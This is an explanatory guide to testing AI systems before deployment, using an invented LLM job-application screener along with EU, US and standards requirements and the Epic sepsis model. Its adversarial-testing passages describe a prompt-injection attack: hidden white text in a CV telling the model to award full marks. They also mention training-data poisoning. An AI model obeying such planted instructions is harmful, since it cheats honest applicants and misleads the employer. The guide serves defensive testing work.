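# Testing AI systems before deployment: accuracy, fairness, adversarial and regression tests

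## What each of the four tests checks

Pre-deployment testing examines how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves before anyone relies on it. Organisations that build or buy such systems, for example to summarise patient notes, flag fraud or sort job applications, commonly run four kinds of test. Accuracy testing measures how often the system is right. Fairness testing compares its results across legally protected groups, such as women and men. Adversarial testing measures how well it withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail. Regression testing checks whether an update has broken something that used to work.

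The division into four is a convention, and official guidance divides the field in other ways. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a 2025 framework from Britain's Cross-Government Testing Community, has nine modules, which also cover explainability, speed and how well the system fits with the software around it. The Australian Government's *Statement 27*, part of a standard for public agencies, treats fairness as part of functional performance testing, which agencies must do. *Statement 28* recommends adversarial testing. Each of the four tests catches faults that the other three miss, so a good result on one cannot replace a missing result on another.

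An invented example shows how the tests differ. A large employer wants to use a tool that screens job applications. The tool converts each application to plain text and sends it, with the job description and written instructions, to a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. The LLM returns a score. Applications that score above a set level, called the decision threshold, go to a recruiter, and the rest get a rejection letter.

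### Four faults in one tool

Accuracy testing runs the system on cases with known right answers and counts how often its output matches them. The result is a rate for each type of error, with a margin of error that depends on the number of cases. Suppose a job requires a current driving licence, but the screening tool accepts expired ones. The tool makes this mistake for men and women alike, no attacker is involved, and every earlier version did the same. Accuracy testing would therefore find the mistake, while fairness, adversarial and regression tests would miss it.

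Fairness testing splits the same counts by protected characteristic, a trait such as sex, race, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination, and compares the resulting rates between groups. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), a specification from the two main international standards bodies, defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of some people or groups compared with others. A low overall error rate can hide such a difference because it combines the errors from all groups. For example, if the invented screener marks down applicants for gaps in employment, it may reject many well-qualified mothers and still be right about most applications.

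Adversarial testers look for ways that someone could deliberately manipulate the system. For example, an applicant might hide a line of white text in a CV telling the LLM to award full marks. Accuracy, fairness and regression tests may miss this. If past applications contain no such line, the screener could score well on them, treat every group alike and reproduce its old answers exactly, yet still be fooled by anyone who knew the trick. Adversarial testers first write a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what the attackers want, what they can reach and how many tries they get. They then attack the system and record what worked and the share of attempts that succeeded. The Australian Government also includes attacks made before a buyer sees the product, such as poisoning the data on which a model trains.

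Regression testing means rerunning a fixed set of cases, the regression suite, whenever any part of the system changes, and comparing the new version's answers with the old version's case by case. Suppose the supplier of the invented screener installs a newer LLM. The tool now gets 40 applications right that it used to get wrong, but it also rejects 40 good applications that it used to advance, all of them in a two-column layout. The error rate is unchanged, and if the new mistakes fall evenly on men and women, the group comparison may be unchanged too. Only the case-by-case comparison shows the 40 negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

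The tests can overlap. An accuracy tester would also find the two-column fault by breaking the errors down by page layout, but would first have to think to check layout.

### Why ordinary software testing is not enough

A conventional program follows written rules, so a tester can check it against them. *Evaluation-driven approach* gives the example of an eligibility rule that requires income below £20,000 and savings below £5,000. The tester tries someone who meets both conditions, someone who fails one, someone who fails both, and someone with an income of exactly £20,000. A few such cases make the tester nearly certain that the program applies the rule correctly.

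An LLM learns how to score job applications through training, so testers have no written rule to check it against. Instead, they collect example applications, establish which ones deserved to go forward, and check whether the tool's scores match. Software engineers call the means of telling a pass from a failure a test oracle, and labelled answers are the most natural oracle, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). Labelled answers are scarce, though, because teams that start from a ready-made model no longer have to assemble a large labelled dataset to build their tool, so they often reach testing without one.

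*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) addresses this difficulty in hiring. Researchers lack a large set of résumés whose true ranking is known and on which LLMs have not already trained, so Castleman constructed a dataset. Many models could not consistently select the résumé describing the better-qualified candidate. In a note to their definition of "ground truth", the label on a test case, ISO/IEC also warn that the label need not match the real-world value. In a hiring test, for example, the label "qualified" means that somebody judged the applicant to be qualified.

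Metamorphic testing checks how outputs respond to a change in the input, so it works without labels. For example, rewording a CV without changing the qualifications should not change the decision. Chen and Xiao (2026) ran this check on six LLM set-ups in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They wrote candidate profiles at controlled levels of competence and gave each one several presentations, varying the wording, structure and polish. The set-up that was best at identifying stronger candidates, built on Llama-3.1-8B, reversed 29.6% of its matched decisions between pairs of candidates when only the presentation changed. A Mistral model reversed 41.4%. Both are small models and well behind the current best, so the percentages may not hold for a tool bought today. The finding more likely to hold is that even the set-up best at identifying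 stronger candidates was unstable, which a test of that ability alone would have missed.

Many AI outputs also have no single correct form. Two summaries of the same application can differ in every sentence and both be acceptable. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) points out that this weakens the traditional check for an exact match. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in several steps using other software, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes their correctness as "distributional rather than point-valued". In practice, the tester asks what share of runs is acceptable.

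Repeated runs also matter because the same input can give different outputs. Some of this variation is by design, since LLMs normally choose each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. But outputs can vary even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which a model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

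The cause was traffic on the server. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly alters the total, and the server changes that order depending on how many requests it is processing together. When the researchers kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical. This also slowed the model down. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42, even after some tuning. An employer that rents an LLM on somebody else's servers cannot make this change alone.

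An applicant to the invented employer whose score falls close to the threshold could therefore advance on Monday and be rejected on Tuesday with the same CV. The Australian Government's *Statement 26* warns agencies that a single run may not be enough to decide whether a test case passes. It suggests repeating the case and setting thresholds for the results. Where no full specification of correct behaviour exists, it suggests comparing the AI system with a reference, such as an earlier version or the manual process the system would replace.

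The screener needs ordinary software testing in addition to these four tests, because its file converter and database are conventional programs that can fail like any other software.

### The model and the system under test

The system under test is the exact combination of model, prompts, retrieved documents, filters, settings and decision threshold that the testers are judging. ISO/IEC treat model testing as a separate level, after tests of individual pieces of code and before tests of how the pieces work together. Testing the model helps to locate a fault, but it cannot establish whether the whole system is fit for use.

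In hiring, for example, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) gave four LLMs pairs of résumés, and all four picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Two picked it less than half the time when it came first. Whether a screening tool presents applications singly or in pairs is part of the system's design, and testing the LLM one way reveals little about how it performs the other way. The same audit found that the same score on a 0–100 scale means different things for different LLMs. An employer that switches LLMs but keeps the old threshold therefore changes who gets an interview, perhaps without intending to.

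Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit body under the country's media and technology regulator, built a trial around this distinction in 2025. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, it matched 17 organisations that were deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. It required the firms to test the application and not just the underlying model, reasoning that every connection to existing data and software adds a place where things can go wrong. The participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for unsafe content. Most needed test data specific to their own use.

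A model's developer seldom knows everything customers will do with it, and customers lack the developer's technical insight. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards institute, describes this gap and distinguishes verification from validation. Verification establishes that a product meets its specification, and a supplier can do it. Validation establishes that the product suits a particular use, and it requires knowledge of that use, which the customer has. The Australian Government's *Evaluate* adds that an agency may have to install a purchased system and connect it to its own environment before formal testing can begin. It also advises asking the supplier whether the product keeps learning while in use, since such a product can change its behaviour without a new version number.

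Organisations define "testing" and "evaluation" differently. *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), from Britain's Central Digital and Data Office, uses "testing" for the whole system and "evaluation" for the model. NIST uses "evaluation" for any structured judgement against criteria and "testing" for one method of reaching that judgement. A buyer who hears that a supplier has "evaluated" a product should ask which version was evaluated, with which prompts and settings, and on whose data.

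### Testing and assurance

Assurance gives people other than the testers grounds to rely on the evidence that testing produces. The term comes from accountancy, and the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of a system. The engineers who tested the invented screener may know how it performs, but applicants, a trade union or a regulator can't know this until somebody shows them the results and explains how the engineers got them. One way to do so is a bias audit, which is a documented comparison of a system's results across protected groups, often by an outside party.

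In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) define an audit as an examination of outcomes, usually after deployment. Assurance, as they define it, also examines how the organisation designed, built and released the system, and it continues throughout the system's life. They want outsiders to do this work because people checking their own product have a conflict of interest. They tried their method on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts. This is enough to show that people can use the method, but they assume, without trying to demonstrate it, that a sound process leads to a sound system, so good documentation can't replace test results.

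Independence does not guarantee competence either. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British assurance market and calls the quality of what they sell "currently unclear". Assurance firms complain that clients withhold the information they need. Anyone who receives an assurance report would do well to ask for the counts behind its findings.

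### Reading the counts

The hypothetical screener's counts come from a test set of 2,000 past applications, 1,200 from men and 800 from women. A confusion table compares what the screener did with each application to what it should have done.

Men (invented data):

| | Advanced | Rejected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qualified | 442 | 78 | 520 |
| Not qualified | 102 | 578 | 680 |
| Total | 544 | 656 | 1,200 |

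Women (invented data):

| | Advanced | Rejected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qualified | 224 | 56 | 280 |
| Not qualified | 62 | 458 | 520 |
| Total | 286 | 514 | 800 |

The rows show the right answer and the columns show the tool's decision. In the women's table, the 224 qualified applicants whom the tool advanced are true positives, and the 458 unqualified applicants whom it rejected are true negatives. The other two cells count the tool's mistakes. The 56 false negatives are qualified women whom the tool rejected, so they never reached a recruiter, and the 62 false positives are unqualified women whom it advanced, which took up some of the recruiter's time.

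Most test results are one of these numbers divided by another, and the choice of divisor changes what the result means. Of the 280 qualified women, 224 went forward (top row), a true positive rate of 80%. Of the 520 unqualified women, 62 went forward (second row), a false positive rate of about 12%. Of the 286 women who went forward, 224 were qualified (first column), or 78%. The tool was right about 682 of all 800 women, just over 85%. A supplier could truthfully quote 78, 80 or 85% as the tool's success rate with women, so any percentage needs to be reported with its divisor.

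The two tables combined contain 1,702 correct decisions out of 2,000, with 134 qualified applicants rejected and 164 unqualified ones advanced. These totals are enough to calculate an overall error rate, but comparing men and women requires the separate tables. Testers must therefore record group membership, where they lawfully can, before they start counting. Neither table covers hidden text in a CV or the tool's decisions before its last update.

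### The order of work

Testers first choose which tests to run, based on the legal duties that apply and the harm the system could do. NIST's latest draft guidance, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), likewise has organisations build an assessment from their own objectives. Testers then measure accuracy on labelled cases, since a screener that cannot recognise a qualified applicant is not worth testing further. They use the same cases to compare results across groups.

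Adversarial tests make most sense once the prompts, filters and threshold are settled, because changing any of them changes the system being tested. Fixing a weakness that the tests find also changes the system. For example, a filter that removes hidden text from CVs may also remove legitimate text, so testers need to measure accuracy and compare results across groups again after adding it.

Once a version has passed all the earlier tests, the testers freeze a regression suite that includes cases from each of them and the attacks that once worked. The system then goes through a pilot, a limited trial on live applications. Someone with the authority to block the release then decides whether to release the system, fix it, restrict it or stop, following a rule written before the results came in. After any later change, the testers rerun the regression suite and any other tests the change could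 have affected. This applies even when the supplier installs a new LLM and the employer changes nothing.

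## Deciding which tests are needed: law, standards and risk

Few laws name the four tests. Most forbid or require a result and leave organisations to work out how to show they have complied. Illinois, for example, bars employers from using AI where it results in illegal discrimination, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*. An employer there cannot tell whether its screening tool complies without comparing results across groups, so it has a reason to run a fairness test even though the ban doesn't mention one.

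A test plan therefore starts with the organisation's duties and turns each into something testers can measure. The law seldom defines how much testing is enough, and for many systems no specific duty applies. In those cases the choice of tests depends on the harm the system could do.

### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act requires testing. Its most detailed rules cover high-risk systems, which include AI that acts as a safety component in regulated products. Cooley, a law firm, gives toys and medical devices as examples. High-risk systems also include those with uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers some employment, education and law-enforcement tools. The invented screener decides which applicants a recruiter sees, so it probably falls under the employment heading. The Act places the testing duties on the provider, which develops the system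 (here, the supplier), and not on the deployer, which uses it (here, the employer).

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text as amended in July 2026, contains the central duty. Providers must test a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into service, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. They choose what to measure and write down the pass mark before running the test. The Act sets no numbers, so a provider could require a true positive rate of 60% for the screener and pass with 61%, but it would have to defend 60% as suitable for a tool that turns people down for jobs.

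Article 9 also requires providers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the test plan must cover more than normal use. For the screener, misuse would include applicants hiding instructions in their CVs. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A supplier whose customers recruit 16-year-old apprentices would need some applications from that age group in its test set.

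The European Commission's *Article 10* requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system. A supplier that had tested the screener only on American CVs for office jobs would struggle to defend it for warehouse jobs in Poland. If a system involves no model training, these rules apply only to its test data. A supplier that builds on somebody else's LLM may dispute whether it is responsible for any training data, but its test data must comply either way.

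Article 10 also requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Strictly, this duty covers only the data, and a tool built on balanced data can still reject qualified women more often than qualified men. Article 9 requires providers to identify risks to fundamental rights and test to find the best ways to reduce them. Read together, the two articles support comparing the tool's decisions for women and men.

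The European Commission's *Article 15* covers accuracy and resistance to attack. It requires providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. A buyer can ask for these figures and check them on its own cases. The article also lists attacks that the provider's defences must address where appropriate, including tampering with training data or ready-made model components, inputs designed to cause a mistake, and attempts to extract confidential information. An adversarial tester can use this list as a first draft of the threat model.

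Robustness requires two kinds of test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes a system's response to deliberately altered inputs from its response to distribution shift, where the cases met in use differ from those used for training or testing. For example, a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine may get images in a different format, with no attacker involved. For the screener, a redesigned application form could have the same effect. An adversarial test would not cover this, so the accuracy test needs to include some applications on the new form.

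None of the three articles mentions regression testing, but Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the system's life. One round of tests before launch cannot show that the system still performs consistently after it changes. Makers of medical AI may also have to follow rules on changes that a regulator has approved in advance.

### New dates and wider access to sensitive data

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, including the screener's, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The EU said it postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than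 expected.

A system sold before the start date is also exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Cooley's lawyers read the exemption as covering a type of product, so a supplier that sells one copy of the screener in November 2027 could keep selling the same version. A private employer that buys a hiring tool in 2028 therefore can't assume that it has passed the tests in Article 9. Replacing the LLM might well count as a significant change, and the buyer should ask how the supplier would treat a replacement.

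The amendment also affects fairness testing, because testers can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The employer could compare the screener's results for men and women under ordinary data protection rules, but would need a special legal basis to compare them by ethnicity or disability.

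Previously the AI Act gave that basis only to providers of high-risk systems. The new artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, in an online edition of the Act, extends it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. They may use special-category data to detect and correct bias only where this is strictly necessary, and must meet six conditions:

- no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job
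- technical limits prevent re-use, and security measures such as pseudonymisation protect the data
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access
- nobody passes the data to other parties or lets them see it
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first
- its records explain why it needed this data.

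The ban on access by other parties complicates sharing the records with an outside auditor, and is worth raising with a lawyer before signing the audit contract.

The Commission had proposed a looser test of plain necessity. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the strict test, as National Law Review reports, and Parliament and the member states restored it, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a is only a permission and creates no obligation to look for bias.

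### How far the European standards have got

A provider can show compliance with the AI Act more easily by following a harmonised standard, a technical standard written to support an EU law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks a finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

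One standard, EN 18286, has got this far. It sets out how a provider should define, run and maintain a quality management system. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, it became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal. The standard changes less for testers than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests. That announcement, from the European standards bodies that wrote the standard, says it "changes everything", but testers still need to know which error rates to measure and how many CVs to collect.

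The standards closest to testing were still drafts in July 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists risk management, bias, dataset quality and cybersecurity among the unfinished subjects. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for national comment in May, as did the cybersecurity draft, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The bias draft, as described in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, covers bias in the data used to assess a system, so a lopsided test set would itself count as a problem.

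The standards bodies have tried to speed up their work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it wins approval at the comment stage. The committee then deals with the comments in the next edition, so early editions may contain known faults. The standards bodies also set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that these measures could undermine consensus. Until the remaining standards are published, providers have to choose their own metrics and pass marks and be ready to defend them.

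### US federal agencies and the April 2026 deadline

In the United States, the clearest general duty to test AI before release applies to the federal government. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deploying it. Vought wrote the memorandum, M-25-21, as director of the Office of Management and Budget. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health, or access to employment or housing. It still counts as high-impact if a person checks each decision.

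The tests must reflect the results the agency expects in real use. An agency without access to the code, model or data must test another way. The memorandum suggests sending queries to the system and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor test cases and getting the results back. Querying the system gives stronger evidence, because a vendor that has the test cases can tune the product to them. An independent reviewer inside the agency must also examine the impact assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk.

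Agencies had a year to put these and other safeguards in place, and from 3 April 2026 they had to stop using any high-impact system that lacked them. Small, short pilots are exempt from the testing duty if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and certain other conditions hold. The officer can also waive a requirement, including testing, in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations.

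The results were uneven. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including some in colonoscopy and breast examinations, and had withdrawn four others from deployment. NASA said it had proper guardrails for its one high-impact system, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated inventory and did not reply. Homeland Security, partly shut down at the time, uses an app that identifies people by matching their photographs against a database.

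Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. The Department of Energy did this with two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistants, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These decisions may have been correct, but reclassifying a system takes far less work than testing it, so a reviewer should read the reasons for a low-risk label as carefully as any test result. FedScoop also checked whether agencies had completed their entries, which is weak evidence of how good the tests were.

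### Bank guidance that leaves out generative AI

American banks have long had detailed advice on checking the statistical models they use, for example to score borrowers. On 17 April 2026 three federal regulators replaced the main guidance, which dated from 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the new version as *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Reserve issued its counterpart as letter SR 26-2. The new guidance covers testing during development, validation, monitoring and vendor products. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

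The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses an LLM to score loan applications therefore cannot rely on it, although the LLM may be harder to test than the conventional statistical models the guidance covers. The regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including both excluded types. Even for conventional models, the guidance is not enforceable, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. A bank using an LLM still has good reason to use the same methods, and its existing duties, such as those under discrimination law, still apply.

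### Colorado's replacement law

A legal duty to test can disappear while the reasons for testing remain, as happened in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act covered systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. It would have required developers to document their testing, and deployers to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact. The Act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, most of which applies from 1 January 2027.

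The replacement drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. Deployers must instead tell people when a tool influences an important decision, explain decisions that go against them, and keep records for three years. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, called the original "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). He had brought more interested parties into the negotiations to find a balance.

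The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". It adds that only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so individuals cannot sue under it.

Goodwin's lawyers expect many companies to test anyway. Under the new law, courts hearing claims under existing discrimination laws must divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and neither can shift its share to the other by contract. A company that has tested its tool can more easily show that it took care. This gives companies a reason to test, but mainly those that expect to face a claim. Rejected applicants would still have no test results to look at, and without them may never suspect discrimination. EPIC's objection therefore holds even if Goodwin's prediction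 is right.

### Voluntary standards and government frameworks

The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of international standards covers the concepts, processes, documents and techniques of software testing. The specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in November 2025, explains how to apply the series to AI. Testers keep the usual process but choose tests according to the particular system's risks, including risks from how its makers develop and maintain it.

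The contents of the final draft show that ISO/IEC added specialist tests of data quality and of the model, and new measures of coverage, meaning how much of a system or its possible inputs the tests have exercised. An annex contains a sample risk assessment. Companion parts cover red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and generative systems that take and return text. A team testing an LLM product would need these parts too, and would have to check which have been published, since the Luxembourg data sheet still listed the series as under development in July 2026.

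Britain's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* also ties the depth of testing to risk. Teams first classify a system by its effect on legal rights and safety, the scale of its use and the novelty of the technology. A system that could endanger lives or decide someone's legal position needs exhaustive testing, perhaps with an external audit. A typo-correcting assistant can have lighter checks, but these must still cover every relevant aspect of quality. Teams also write down performance targets at the planning stage, much as Article 9 will require of providers of high-risk systems. The Australian Government's standard makes some tests compulsory for its agencies.

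The table separates the duties from the guidance.

| Document | Is it binding? | Who it covers | What it means for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 10 and 15 | Yes, from 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products) | Providers of high-risk systems | Test before release against pass marks set beforehand; examine data for bias; declare accuracy; address listed attacks |
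| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, with a deadline of 3 April 2026 | US federal agencies using high-impact AI | Test before deployment, even without access to the model |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes, mostly from 1 January 2027 | Developers and deployers of tools that influence important decisions | No explicit testing duty; notices, explanations and records |
| EN 18286 | No, but following it supports a presumption of compliance | Providers under the EU AI Act | Quality management |
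| US bank guidance of April 2026 | No | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | Testing and validation of conventional models; excludes generative AI and agents |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | No | Any organisation | Choosing tests by risk; extra data and model tests |
| UK cross-government framework | No | UK public bodies | Depth of testing in proportion to risk |
| Australian Government standard | Not a law, but it sets requirements for agencies | Australian public agencies | Performance and fairness tests required; adversarial tests recommended |

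### Choosing tests for the screener

Suppose the invented employer recruits in Dublin and Denver. The EU's high-risk duties will apply to the employer's supplier from December 2027, unless the product is already on sale by then and its design stays the same. In Colorado, the employer will have to notify applicants and explain rejections. If it also hired in New York City, Local Law 144 would require a bias audit. The supplier might claim the AI Act's exemption for systems that perform a narrow procedural task. That exemption could cover a program that only converts CVs to plain text, but is unlikely to cover one that sends rejection letters.

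The possible harm is large enough to justify all four tests even without these laws. In the invented test set, the screener rejected 134 qualified people out of 2,000 applicants. If the employer receives 50,000 similar applications a year, the screener would reject about 3,350 qualified people (134 ÷ 2,000 × 50,000). They would each get a letter but have no way of knowing that the tool was wrong, so the employer can't count on complaints to reveal the fault and has to find it through testing.

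Even here, the testers can shorten or drop some tests. Applicants see only a letter, so they have little chance of extracting other people's data from the screener, and a brief check for leaks is enough. A fuller check would be needed if the employer added a chat window where applicants could ask about their results. The AI Act's rule on feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, applies to systems that keep learning in use. The screener's LLM stays fixed between updates, so the testers can drop the feedback-loop check once the supplier has confirmed this in writing. The written plan should give a reason for each reduction, so that someone can later check whether it still holds.

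### Choosing tests for an internal chatbot

In another invented example, the employer also wants a chatbot that answers staff questions about expenses and IT support. The chatbot draws only on a handbook that every employee can already read, and it can't change any records. Since it makes no decisions about people, the high-risk rules do not apply. Staff ask it 400 questions a week. If 5% of the answers are wrong and each wrong answer wastes ten minutes, staff lose 20 × 10 = 200 minutes a week, or a little over three hours. The person who asked will usually discover the mistake, for example when the finance team returns a claim.

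The test plans for the two systems might look like this:

| Test | Screener (invented) | Internal chatbot (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2,000 labelled applications, with a pass mark for each type of error | 100 real questions, with answers checked by the finance and IT teams |
| Fairness | Results by sex and age, and by ethnicity and disability where lawful | No comparison of selection rates; questions in imperfect English and a trial with a screen reader |
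| Adversarial | Hidden text, altered files and other attacks from a written threat model | One afternoon of attempts to produce false or offensive answers |
| Regression | Full suite after any change | The same 100 questions after any change |

The chatbot doesn't select people, so there are no selection rates to compare. It still needs a small fairness check because it could serve some staff worse than others. The adversarial test is short because a successful attack would reveal only what the attacker could already read in the handbook. Regression testing takes little work once the 100 questions exist, and it is worth doing because a new LLM could easily start misquoting the expenses limit.

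This lighter plan depends on what the chatbot can access and how people use it. If the IT team connects it to personnel files, an attacker could extract valuable data, and an afternoon of test attacks is no longer enough. If a manager starts asking it which of five employees to promote, it is influencing decisions about people's careers, even if it wasn't meant to. The employer would then have to block such requests or test the chatbot for that use as thoroughly as it tests the screener.

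## Accuracy testing: test data, pass marks and margins of error

The test plan for the invented screener calls for 2,000 labelled applications and a pass mark for each type of error. The testers first have to define what counts as a right answer, collect the applications, label them and decide how much certainty they need. A mistake in any step can give a poor system a good score. American hospitals had this problem with a widely used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

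### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and they can set it to alert staff when a score passes a threshold. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, so a perfect model gets 1 and random scores get 0.5.

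Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital from 2018 and 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). They compared its scores with which patients had developed sepsis and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 it caught.

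Much of the gap between the two figures came from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model tested this way gets credit for spotting patients whom staff have already spotted. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and left out alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but measured something less useful to a hospital.

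Later tests supported the lower figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. Scores at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. It performed better than the first version at every site. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. By August 2025, 95 organisations were using it, while more than 100 still used the original.

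The second version makes the stronger case for testing on one's own data, because this time the vendor's figure held up but still omitted what a hospital needed to know. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at those thresholds did not have sepsis. A hospital that used another health system's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected, or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. The employer in the invented example runs a similar risk if it relies on a figure its supplier obtained from other companies' applicants.

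### Deciding what counts as correct

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, advises testers to write down exactly what they are measuring before they choose a test. What they decide to measure can change the result a great deal. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) scored the second Epic model on the same 198,494 hospital visits under three established definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition, and the number of patients with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. Each definition has a proper use, such as research or hospital quality reporting, so a vendor could honestly quote any of the three AUROCs.

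For the screener, "qualified" might mean that the applicant meets every essential requirement, or that the applicant would do the job well. The employer cares more about the second, but can observe it only for people it hired. The testers therefore choose the first and judge it from the application alone. A good result will show that the tool applies the job requirements correctly, but not that it finds good workers.

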